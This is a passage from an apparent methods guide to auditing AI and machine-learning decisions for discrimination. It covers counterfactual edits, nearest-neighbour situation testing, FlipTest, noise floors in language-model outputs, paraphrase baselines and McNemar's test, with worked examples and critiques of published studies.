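The nine versions in their example are hard to interpret, however, because each changes at least two characteristics at once. One turns a young man who lives near the job and speaks only French into an older woman who lives far away and also speaks English. If her score stays the same, the extra language may have offset a penalty on age, sex or distance.

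The pipeline's check on qualifications has a more basic flaw. It measures how far the résumé's match with the job has moved, using the same score that the audit is meant to test. Suppose the ranking system takes 0.05 off every woman's score. The check will report a drift of 0.05, and a tester who rejects those pairs as badly written will throw away the evidence of bias. A sounder procedure keeps the system under test out of the checks:

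1. Use a separate program to extract the employers, dates, degrees and skills from both versions, and reject the pair if they differ.
2. Hide the cue and ask people who know the job to rate the qualifications in each version.
3. Compare the grammar, length and layout, which should match unless the cue itself is meant to change them.
4. Ask other people what each version suggests about the applicant's age, class, religion and health, to catch any second signal.
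5. Count the rejected pairs for each group. If far more pairs fail for one group, the remaining ones may no longer represent the original applications.

### Edited faces and voices

The same problem is harder to control in images. An image generator asked to turn a man's portrait into a woman's may also lengthen the hair, add make-up or widen the smile, because these features are often correlated with sex in photographs. Darkening someone's skin changes the face's contrast with the hair and background, and the generator may also alter the nose or lips.

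The tester can separate some of these effects by changing each feature on its own. Suppose an invented model scores portraits of the same applicant as follows:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Woman | 0.68 | 0.60 |

An edit from a short-haired man to a long-haired woman shifts the score by −0.10, but −0.08 of that comes from the hair. Whether the −0.08 counts as bias is partly a value judgment, as with income in the loan example. Editing can also leave visible traces. If the base input is an untouched photograph, it should go through the same software without any change to sex or skin colour, so that both pictures carry similar traces.

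Raising the pitch of a man's voice can make him sound artificial rather than female, and changing an accent may also change the speed and clarity of the speech. Many systems turn speech into text before they assess it, so the tester should compare the transcripts of the original and altered recordings. If they differ, errors in speech recognition may have caused the change in the prediction. In that case, the speaker is still at a disadvantage, but the developer needs to fix the speech recogniser rather than the model that scores the answers.

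## Comparing predictions for similar people

A tester can also compare the decisions received by real people who resemble the *complainant*, the person who may have suffered discrimination. Some of these people should belong to the complainant's protected group and some should not. Because everyone in the comparison exists, this method avoids the impossible records that changing an input can create, such as the female husband. It works on past decisions too, including human decisions that nobody can rerun. But no two people are identical, so the tester has to decide which differences between them matter.

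### Situation testing with nearest neighbours

*Situation testing* began as a legal method in which similar people who differ in a protected attribute put themselves in the same situation, such as applying for a job. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011), in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*, adapted it to records of decisions. ("k-NN" stands for "k nearest neighbours".) For a woman whom a bank has refused a loan, the steps are:

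1. Choose the features on which people should be similar, leaving out sex, and a formula for the distance between two people.
2. Find the k women closest to her.
3. Find the k men closest to her.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for this gap and check whether it includes the largest gap considered acceptable, usually zero.

The distance between two people is an average over the chosen features. A category such as district contributes 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. A number such as income contributes the difference between their values divided by the range in the data.

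This formula gives a mismatch in a category the same weight as the largest possible difference in a number, which can produce odd neighbours. Suppose incomes run from 20 to 120 thousand and the complainant earns 50 thousand. A man who earns 60 thousand but lives in another district is at a distance of (0.1 + 1) / 2 = 0.55 from her. A man who earns 120 thousand and lives in her district is at a distance of (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35, so the formula counts him as more similar to her.

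Now suppose k is 15, and the bank refused 9 of the 15 women and 4 of the 15 men. The refusal rates are 0.60 and 0.27, a gap of 0.33. The approximate 95% interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The square root comes to 0.170, so the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.667 and just includes zero. A tester who is only looking for harm to women could use a one-sided interval, which starts at 0.05 and excludes zero. With so few people, though, the approximation is poor. Fisher's exact test, which doesn't rely on it, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.07. The result is suggestive at best, and the tester should choose the type of interval before seeing the data.

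Raising k to 30 with the same refusal rates would narrow the two-sided interval to between 0.10 and 0.57. But the extra neighbours are less similar to the complainant. If k keeps growing, the comparison eventually includes everyone and becomes the ordinary gap between the groups' refusal rates.

Luong and his co-authors also used the method to prevent discrimination. They changed the decisions it flagged in the training data before training a new model.

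### Building the comparison around a counterfactual

Situation testing compares a woman who earns $35,000 with men who earn about the same. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) object that her sex may already have lowered her salary, a criticism they take from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Their version still compares her with the women closest to her. To choose the men, it uses a structural causal model to calculate what her features would have been if she were a man, then finds the k men closest to that counterfactual.

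In their example, a woman with a salary of $35,000 and about $7,000 in her account becomes a man with a salary of $50,796 and $13,852 in his. The bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance exceeds $225,000. Her total is about $70,000 and his is about $120,000, so the bank would refuse them both. Adjusting for the effects of sex therefore doesn't automatically give every woman grounds to claim discrimination.

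The researchers generated 5,000 such applicants, 1,712 of them women. In their equations, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average and the account balance by about $5,700. The bank's formula doesn't include sex, but these differences lower the total it compares with its threshold by $43,500. The bank refused 60.9% of the women and 39.2% of the men. When the researchers recalculated every woman's finances as if she were a man, their refusal rate fell to 38.7%.

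A longer paper by the same researchers, also called *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), reports results for these loans and for the law-school data discussed earlier. For the law-school data, it uses an invented admissions rule that combines undergraduate grades and admission test scores and accepts only 2.3% of applicants. The table shows how many complainants had a gap above zero at k = 15, with the number of statistically significant gaps in brackets.

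| Data and protected attribute | Standard method | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school, race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, sex | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Law school, race and sex in separate tests | 5 (0) | 8 (4) |
| Law school, non-White women as one group | 14 (14) | 130 (130) |

The counterfactual version found about five times as many loan cases as the standard method, including all 55 that the standard method found. In the additional cases, the bank had refused 92% of the complainant's female neighbours and 99% of the men with similar finances, but only 5% of the men who resembled her counterfactual. The bank refused men and women with poor finances alike, so the standard method didn't flag these cases. The counterfactual version did, because it treats much of the difference in finances as an effect of sex.

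Finding more cases doesn't make a method more accurate, although Alvarez and Ruggieri say the results validate their method over the standard one. The two methods count different things. The extra loan cases come from a penalty that the researchers built into the data, and a larger penalty would probably have produced more. They acknowledge that testing for indirect discrimination in this way can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that the bank might still be able to justify using salary and balance. In the law school test for sex discrimination, where the causal model contains only a weak effect, the two methods found almost the same number of cases, and the counterfactual version found fewer significant ones.

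The researchers test each of the 1,712 women separately, using the one-sided interval. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone could produce about 86 significant results, which is more than the standard method's 44 but far fewer than 272. The interval formula also fails when everyone in each group gets the same decision. For one complainant, the model refused every woman and no man, and the interval ran from 1.00 to 1.00, which implies complete certainty from a sample of 32 people.

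Anyone who copies the formula should use the 2025 version. The 2023 paper prints a minus sign between the two terms under the square root, though its code is correct. In the example with 9 and 4 refusals, that error would shrink the interval to between 0.23 and 0.44 and make a borderline result look clear.

### What the neighbours add to a single counterfactual

A tester who can run the model can compare its decision on the complainant with its decision on her counterfactual, as counterfactual fairness requires. In the loan data, this comparison found 376 women whom the bank refused but would have accepted as men. When Alvarez and Ruggieri included each woman and her counterfactual among the neighbours, their method found 420 cases at k = 15, including all 376.

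The other 44 women would have received the same decision as men, but the bank's decisions differed between the women and men they were compared with. For one of the 44, the bank had refused half the women in the comparison and none of the men. Alvarez and Ruggieri regard this as discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses, because a borderline complainant can get the same decision as a woman or a man even when similar women and men get different ones. The comparison is evidence about a pattern among similar people, but it doesn't show that this woman would have been treated differently if she were a man.

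The reverse also happens. For another complainant, the bank refused all 16 women, including her, and the 15 real men closest to her male counterfactual, but accepted the counterfactual himself. Given the causal model, she would have got the loan as a man, even though the refusals of similar men make the pattern look weak.

### Combined attributes

A non-White woman might suffer discrimination because of her race, her sex or the combination. Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the combination in two ways. In the first, they ran separate tests for race and sex and counted a woman only if both showed a gap, which lawyers call *multiple discrimination*. They found 8 cases among about 1,830 non-White women. In the second, they tested for *intersectional discrimination* by treating non-White women as a single group and comparing them with everyone else. They found 130 cases, including all 8 from the first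 test.

They conclude that testing each attribute separately fails to detect intersectional discrimination. That is true if both tests must find discrimination, but the figures don't show an extra penalty for being both non-White and a woman. For the 122 women whom only the intersectional test found, the race test compared average refusal rates of 93% and 23%, and the sex test compared 96% and 94%. Race alone accounts for most of the gap, and the separate tests missed these women because the sex test found almost no difference. To learn whether the combination itself matters, a tester would need to compare non-White women with White women and with non-White men, and check whether the gaps are larger than race and sex would separately produce.

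### Pairing whole groups with FlipTest

Nearest-neighbour matching can pair many women with the same man. Suppose three women have 1, 3 and 5 years' experience, three men have 4, 7 and 9, and an employer hires anyone with at least 6. The man with 4 years is the closest match for all three women. The employer rejects all four of them, so the comparison finds no difference.

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) instead uses *optimal transport*, which pairs each woman with a different man so that the sum of the squared distances within pairs is as small as possible. Here the best pairing is 1 with 4, 3 with 7, and 5 with 9, which gives 9 + 16 + 16 = 41. The employer rejects the women with 3 and 5 years' experience but hires their counterparts. The pairing matches the least experienced woman with the least experienced man and so on up, so it reflects the difference in experience between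 the groups that nearest neighbours missed.

The tester then examines two *flip sets*. One contains the women whom the employer rejected but whose counterparts it hired, and the other contains the women whom it hired but whose counterparts it rejected. For each set, a feature report shows the average difference between the women and their counterparts on each feature, and how consistently that difference goes in the same direction.

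Finding the exact pairing takes too long for large datasets, and the result can change a lot with the sample. Black and colleagues therefore approximate it with two neural networks. One turns each woman's record into a man's, keeping the changes small, while the other is trained to distinguish these records from those of real men. This approximation loses some of the advantage of using real people, because the counterparts are generated records that resemble those of real men.

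To see how many flips the approximation causes, the researchers tested a model that used only features with the same distribution in both groups. A perfect mapping would have left the flip sets almost empty. With the approximate mapping, they contained 167 and 148 of 10,000 people, or about 3% in total, so flip sets of that size are not evidence of bias.

### How equal flip sets can hide a problem

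The researchers' main example uses an artificial dataset in which the employer knows only hair length and work experience. Women tend to have longer hair and less experience. A learning method designed to equalise hiring rates produced a model that rewards both long hair and experience, because favouring long hair makes up for women's shorter experience. The model hired 30% of the women and 27% of the men, which looks close to equal.

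FlipTest gave a different picture. Out of 10,000 women, the model rejected 715 whose counterparts it hired and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. The feature report explains why:

| Flip set | Number of women | Experience compared with counterparts | Hair length compared with counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected, counterpart hired | 715 | 1.3 standard deviations less | 0.5 standard deviations longer |
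| Hired, counterpart rejected | 1,215 | 0.6 standard deviations less | 1.6 standard deviations longer |

The women who lost out had less experience than their counterparts, and the women who gained had much longer hair. Those who lost out also had shorter hair and more experience than women in general. The model was therefore helping long-haired women at the expense of short-haired people of either sex, including better-qualified women. The flip sets alone don't establish this, since hair length could have been a proxy for another feature, but the model did weight hair length directly, at 1.4 compared with 1.2 for experience.

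The flip sets differ in size by 500 women, or 5 percentage points, but the hiring rates differ by only about 3 points. An exact pairing would make these two figures equal, so the approximation has added some error. When the researchers mapped the men to women instead, the corresponding sets contained 774 and 1,075 people, a difference of 3 points. Running the mapping in both directions is an easy way to check its accuracy.

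Black and colleagues prove that, for groups of equal size and an exact pairing, the two flip sets are the same size if and only if the hiring rates are equal. Suppose an employer hires 300 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men. If 120 of the hired women have rejected counterparts, the other 180 have hired counterparts. That leaves 120 hired men, who must be paired with rejected women, so each flip set contains 120 women. But if the hired women in the first set are all under 30 and the rejected women in the second are all over 50, the effects on the two age groups are opposite even though the totals are equal, so the tester has to check who is in each set as well as how large it is.

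### What FlipTest found in other data

The researchers also tested a model based on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which used arrest data to estimate people's risk of involvement in a shooting. They deliberately biased their model by making it rely only on age and narcotics arrests, the second of which correlates with race. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them (35%) had White counterparts whom it marked as low risk. The reverse happened for only 4 people. The feature report correctly ranked narcotics arrests first. This shows that the method can find a planted bias, but it isn't evidence about the list Chicago used.

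When the researchers looked only at people whose original risk score was high, the result was less reliable. The model marked 102 Black people as low risk and their White counterparts as high risk, apparently favouring the Black people. But this group included only 629 White people, nearly all of them young, so the mapping had to pair some older Black people with much younger White ones. Mapping in the opposite direction produced sets of very different sizes. Optimal transport finds the best available pairs, but these may be poor comparisons if the groups barely overlap.

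In the law-school data, FlipTest gave nearly the same result as the causal model used by Kusner and colleagues. It found 835 flips, meaning Black applicants whom a classifier placed in the bottom half of the class but whose White counterparts it placed in the top half. The causal model produced 811. Black and colleagues present this as a sign that their method can match a causal analysis without causal assumptions. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier placed no Black applicant in the top half, so every White counterpart placed there produced a flip, whichever method generated the counterpart.

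### The version in Amazon SageMaker

AWS's *Counterfactual Fliptest (FT)*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes a metric in its SageMaker service for building models. Despite the name, it uses nearest neighbours instead of optimal transport:

FT = (F⁺ − F⁻) / n

F⁺ is the number of people in the disfavoured group who got an unfavourable prediction while their nearest neighbours in the favoured group got a favourable one. F⁻ is the number with the opposite result, and n is the size of the disfavoured group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the disfavoured group loses more often than it gains. Black and colleagues swap the two symbols, so their F⁺ contains the women who were hired while their counterparts were rejected.

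The two methods can give different results for the same decisions. For the three women and three men above, FlipTest finds that two of the women were disadvantaged. With one neighbour per woman, the SageMaker score is zero, because the closest man was rejected as well.

The score also combines gains and losses in a single number, so it can hide the problem in the hair-length example. For FlipTest's pairs, the formula would give (715 − 1,215) / 10,000 = −0.05. A tester who saw only this figure might conclude that the model was almost neutral or slightly favoured women. AWS explains that values near zero occur when the two kinds of flip balance out, so a score near zero does not mean that there were no flips.

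### Who decides which people are similar

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, illustrate the choice of whom to compare with a university that grants tenure based only on the number of publications. It denies tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and was also denied, so comparing her with him suggests equal treatment. Vincent has 18 papers and has tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, Vincent might be the fairer comparison, and her claim of discrimination would look much stronger.

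They argue that any measure of similarity contains a judgment about what should count, so nobody can present these tests as neutral. They draw on the legal theorist Peter Westen, who argued that the principle of treating equals equally is circular because it can't be applied until someone decides who is equal. They don't argue that either man is always the right choice, but suggest that in hiring, the people affected by the decision and those responsible for it should agree on how much weight each skill gets.

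Another option is to learn the weights from data, as in *Learning a Fair Distance Function* (Lenders and Calders, 2021). *From Laws to Algorithms Detecting Unfairness in Machine Learning Models* (2024) describes the need for a distance function as a drawback of comparing individuals, and with learned weights the tester at least doesn't have to invent them. But testers can't learn from data which differences ought to matter. If past lenders relied heavily on district, for example, a method that learns what drove their decisions may treat people from different districts as not comparable.

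The lender from earlier shows how much this can matter. It deducts 12 points from anyone in a listed district. The complainant is a Black applicant who lives in one and earns 50 thousand. Suppose, unlike before, that some White applicants also live in listed districts. If the distance includes district and income, her 15 closest White neighbours might all live in listed districts and earn about 50 thousand. They would score about 53, as she does, so the lender would refuse them all. It would also refuse her 15 closest Black neighbours, so the gap would be zero.

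If the distance includes only income, her neighbours will still earn about 50 but may live anywhere. Suppose 12 of the 15 Black neighbours and 3 of the 15 White ones live in listed districts. The lender refuses exactly those people, so the gap is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 0.89. The decisions are the same in both tests, but the first test cannot detect discrimination through district because it treats district as a legitimate difference between applicants. The second treats district as irrelevant, so it would wrongly indicate discrimination if the lender had a good reason to use it.

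Black and colleagues found the same problem when they compared FlipTest with FairTest, an older tool that searches for subgroups in which a model's output correlates with a protected attribute. They invented two groups of 10,000 people, averaging 3 and 1 prior arrests, and a model that rated people with more arrests as higher risk. FairTest detected the overall disparity, but the correlation weakened when it compared people with similar numbers of arrests. FlipTest paired people with different numbers of arrests and found 2,572 members of the first group who were rated high risk while their counterparts were rated low risk, and none in the other direction.

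Black and colleagues suggest comparing people with similar arrest records if arrests strongly indicate reoffending, but say that matching people on a feature is harder to justify if it has nothing to do with crime. The choice is difficult when a feature predicts the outcome and also reflects past discrimination, as arrests may do if police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. The tester can then run the comparison with and without the feature and report both gaps, since neither is wrong.

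Sometimes there is nobody suitable to compare. If every Black applicant lives in a listed district and no White applicant does, as in the original example, a program will still return the 15 nearest White applicants. The lender approves all of them, so the program reports a gap of 1.0 between people who differ on the feature that decided the outcome. Setting a maximum distance would exclude these neighbours and show that the data contain no close match. To measure how the district affects the applicant's score, the tester has to go back to changing the district in her application.

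## Telling a real shift from the model's ordinary instability

A language model can approve an application on one run and reject the same application on the next. A small change in wording may also alter its answer, whatever the words are about. If swapping a name changes 9% of decisions, the tester still has to find out how many would have changed anyway and whether the changes favour one group.

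### What each measure misses

The flip rate doesn't reflect the direction of changes, so 50 lost approvals and 50 gained ones give the same rate as 100 lost ones. It also leaves out changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a fall in the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.85.

The net shift keeps the sign of each change, and a tester who has the model's probabilities can use it to detect that fall of 0.10. But opposite effects cancel out, for example when a name helps applicants for nursing jobs and harms applicants for engineering jobs.

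Divergence measures compare all the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. If P holds the probabilities for the base input and Q those for the changed input, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(k) log [ P(k) / Q(k) ]

summed over the answers k. It has no upper limit, and exchanging P and Q changes the result. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids both problems by comparing P and Q with their average, M:

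JSD = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 to 1. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 has the same JSD, 0.02, as a rise from 0.85 to 0.95, so the measure can't show who benefits. It also requires the model's probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

A signed regression coefficient does show direction. The tester sets d to +1 for a swap towards one group, say from male to female, and to −1 for a swap the other way, then fits

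Δ = β × d + error

Here Δ is the change in the output, usually in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). A negative β means making the person female lowers the output and making them male raises it. Log-odds are useful because probabilities near 0 or 1 have little room to move, but a large change in log-odds can be a small change in probability. A β of −0.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, but a probability of 99% only to 98.4%. Like the net shift, β is an average, so it can hide opposite effects.

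### How often a model disagrees with itself

The *noise floor* is how often the output changes when the tester reruns the same input. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for language models that work through a patient's case in steps, from triage to prescribing. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times and compared each case's runs with one another. Their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different decisions in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

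The floor varied a lot between decisions. It was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, perhaps partly because the instructions gave no criteria for caution. Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline decisions. In 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, the model gave the same answer all ten times. A test set full of borderline applicants will therefore tend to have a higher floor than one full of clear cases.

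Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of publicly known size had the lowest and highest floors, so a tester can't guess the floor from a model's size.

In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Repeating the original description changed 5 of 24. A wording error in the reference prompts affected both counts, so the pilot can't be used to draw conclusions about race, but someone who saw only the first count might have reported noise as bias.

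Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, reduces the noise. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave the same answer each time an input was repeated. For the fourth, the rate of disagreement between repeated runs fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. The rate was still 2.3% for a model on a cloud service, possibly because such services process requests in varying batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

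*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) removes random sampling so that any shift comes from the phrase it adds about the patient. But the base input has no added phrase, and an irrelevant phrase might also have caused a shift.

Temperature zero also tests a different system from the one in use, unless the organisation runs its model that way. If a perturbation lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 51% to 49%, the model would go from always approving her to never approving her at temperature zero, making a two-point shift look like a complete reversal. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise and recommends averaging repeated answers instead. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the floor for Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model, but voting also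 tests a different system unless the organisation uses it too.

### Why subtracting the floor doesn't work

It is tempting to subtract the noise floor from the flip rate and call the rest bias. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this fails for yes/no decisions. If the model approves the base input with probability p and the changed input with probability q, and the runs are independent, then

expected flip rate = ½ [ 2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q) ] + (p − q)²

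The first part is the average of the two inputs' noise floors. The effect of the change enters only as a square, so its contribution is very small.

Suppose a new name lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 40%. Two runs on the same input would disagree 50% of the time with the original name and 48% of the time with the new one. These floors average 49%, and the square of the change in approval chance, 0.10², adds 1 point, so the expected flip rate between the two names is 50%. This equals the floor for the original name, so a tester who measured only that floor would find no excess and would miss the 10-point drop in approval chance.

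Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the floor for both versions and for each type of decision, with the runs in random order in case the service changes during the test. They treat a flip rate no higher than the floor as uninformative and test the direction of the flips separately.

The floor also has to come from comparable runs. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) ran both versions of each case with the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, wherever the service allowed it. Sharing a seed can remove some noise from the comparison. But the floor must come from runs with different seeds, so they also calculated the flip rate between versions with different seeds.

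### Comparing the shift with a neutral edit

Rerunning the same prompt shows how much of the change is chance, but not how strongly the model reacts to new wording. To measure that, the tester makes a *neutral edit*, a change that should not affect the decision, such as a paraphrase.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tried this on 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, after removing those in which the patient's sex was medically relevant. They swapped every word that indicated sex, and separately had a language model paraphrase one sentence. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

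| Model | Answers changed by swapping sex | Answers changed by paraphrasing | p-value for the excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Compared with its results on the paraphrases, the smaller model's 14.9% change rate after the sex swap is evidence of general unreliability. Without that comparison, it would look like strong evidence of sensitivity to sex. The larger model changed fewer answers overall, but it changed slightly more after the sex swap than after the paraphrases, and that difference is harder to attribute to wording.

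The neutral edit has to be the same size as the change being tested. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in another set of medical texts, 6% of the answers to one question changed. When they paraphrased 60%, 14% changed. A name swap could therefore look harmless if compared with a heavy paraphrase, and an extensive rewrite could look biased if compared with a light one. Yang and colleagues gave the paraphrasing model up to 50 attempts to match the share of tokens changed to within half a percentage point.

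Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had reported that language models' treatment decisions were sensitive to the patient's sex and style of writing. Using 100 patient descriptions, they asked two sizes of Llama 3.1 whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed tests or a referral. They edited the descriptions in four ways: swapping the patient's sex, removing it, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. They ran 120 tests in total, using five measures: flip rate, KL divergence, JSD, mutual information, and the correlation between the answers before and after the edit.

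Only 5 of the 120 tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing after correction for multiple comparisons. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, none involved sex, and they came from just two of the questions.

In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the sampling noise measured by rerunning the same prompt. Two of these were edits that swapped the patient's sex. In 12 of the 14, the effect did not exceed that of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference, but a tester who had only rerun the prompts would have reported many more effects.

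### Is the paraphrase test too strict?

A long list of null results could also mean that the method can't detect anything, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's sex and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than with paraphrasing. As a negative control, they asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age. In nine of the ten tests, this produced no more change than paraphrasing did. The tenth, KL divergence for the smaller model, was barely significant at p = 0.046.

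These controls show that the method can detect a very large effect and usually ignores a trivial one. They provide less evidence about how well it detects effects of a few percentage points, the size most audits look for.

The main objection is that paraphrases don't preserve meaning perfectly. In one example, the sex swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase changed one too, turning a "somewhat intense" ache into a "fairly intense" one. A doctor might reasonably hear that as worse pain. If paraphrases change the medical content, the baseline includes justified changes in the model's predictions, and an effect of sex has to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say a null result means only that they couldn't distinguish any effect from that of paraphrasing.

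Other neutral edits avoid the problem by adding something irrelevant. Yang and colleagues also tried adding a fixed sentence about a family member at the start, and Bellibatlu and colleagues' pilot included versions with the patient's eye colour and an invented nationality, the latter to check whether the model reacts to rare words.

*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) uses a single placebo word, "standing", in the same position as "White" or "Black". On average across five models, "White" raised F1, a measure of accuracy, by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102, while "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Subtracting the placebo's effect leaves shifts of 0.033 and 0.110, so in this test the racial terms had a larger effect than an arbitrary extra word. As with a single name, though, the result may depend on the word chosen.

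### Equal flip rates in different directions

Suppose a tester changes the name on 1,000 different loan applications. Sixty applicants lose approval and 30 gain it. Paraphrasing the same applications makes 43 applicants lose approval and 42 gain it.

| Change | Lose approval | Gain approval | Flip rate | Net shift | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 60 | 30 | 9.0% | −3.0 points | 10.0 |
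| Paraphrase | 43 | 42 | 8.5% | −0.1 points | 0.01 |

When the name changed, twice as many people lost approval as gained it, while the paraphrase moved almost equal numbers in each direction. The flip rates are nearly equal, so a tester who compared only those would miss this difference and conclude that the name mattered no more than the wording.

McNemar's test looks only at the pairs that flipped. If the change has no effect, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b losses and c gains, the statistic is

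(b − c)² / (b + c)

For the name, this is (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10, and the p-value is about 0.002. For the paraphrase, it is 1/85, and the p-value is about 0.9.

A significant result for the new name and a nonsignificant one for the paraphrase don't prove that the two changes have different effects. The tester should compare them directly by subtracting the output on the paraphrase from the output on the application with the new name. The difference in net shift here is 2.9 points. If the two sets of flips were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 5.5 points, so the evidence that the name did more than the paraphrase is weaker than the p-value of 0.002 suggests. The interval could be narrower because both changes are made to the same applications.

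In Yang and colleagues' replication of an older study of pain treatment, 5 of 28 differences between demographic groups were significant with GPT-2 Large, and in 4 of those 5 the corresponding paraphrase also had a significant effect. They take this as a reason to doubt that the differences were about race, but two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction.

McNemar's test can also miss a real effect when a change makes a decision more likely in some cases and less likely in others. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a change raised the probability of a decision by 10 points in every case, and audits in which the change raised it in half the cases and lowered it in the other half. The table shows how often the test detected an effect.

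| Number of cases | No effect | +10 points in every case | +10 points in half, −10 in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 44.2% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 2.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |

Even with 300 cases, the test almost never detected the opposing effects. To find them, a tester can either run each version many times and estimate the effect for each case, or choose subgroups in advance, such as nursing and engineering jobs, and test each one separately.

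### A small but consistent effect in occupation classification

Yang and colleagues found a clear directional effect in Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) whether the subject of each of 4,472 biographies was a professor or a nurse. They then swapped the gendered words and compared the effect with that of a paraphrase. Making the subject female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.52 in the smaller model and 0.49 in the larger one, and neither drop is plausibly due to chance.

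The same swap flipped predictions only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely flipped a prediction. In a second set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the coefficient was as clear as before.

A shift of this size would change very few decisions if an organisation acted only on the answer "professor" or "nurse", but it could matter more if the organisation ranked people by score.

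### DiscrimEval and its reanalysis

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) presents DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 yes/no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, a visa or a job offer, in which "yes" always benefits the person. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, combined these decisions with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups to produce 9,450 prompts for the company's Claude 2.0 model. They used a regression that let effects vary between decisions to estimate a *discrimination score*, which is how far each characteristic moved the log-odds of "yes" compared with a 60-year-old White man. A score of +1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

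Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the prompts implied them through names instead of stating them, and the effect for Black names was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts in several styles, including bulleted lists, emotional language and careless typing, changed the size of the effects but not their direction. A consistent direction would be surprising if the effects were only random reactions to wording.

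Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and added paraphrases. The raw effects looked similar to the original ones. In the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00, and an age of 100 lowered them by 0.72. But after correction, none of the 14 contrasts in race, gender and age had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. Yang and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the result for Claude 2.0, which is a different model.

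The reanalysis is also narrower than the original study, because none of its five measures takes into account whether a decision moves in a group's favour. It shows no clear evidence that stating a person's race changed the answers more than paraphrasing did, but race may still have moved them more consistently in one direction, as the name did in the loan example. The raw averages suggest that it might have, because all four racial contrasts were positive in both models. However, this evidence is weakened because every contrast uses the same White reference prompts, and Young and Matthews warn against counting such agreement as independent evidence. Comparing the average signed shift for race with the average signed shift for the paraphrases would help settle the question.

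### Fifty names on 20 résumés are not 1,000 cases

A tester who tries 50 replacement names on each of 20 résumés measures 1,000 shifts, but from only 20 résumés. If one résumé happens to be borderline, many of its 50 shifts may be large. Treating all 1,000 shifts as independent would count each of those large shifts as separate evidence, even though they share a cause.

Suppose the effect of changing the name varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 0.10 and between names with a standard deviation of 0.02, and other noise adds a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the net shift is then

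√( 0.10²/20 + 0.02²/50 + 0.10²/1,000 ) = 0.023

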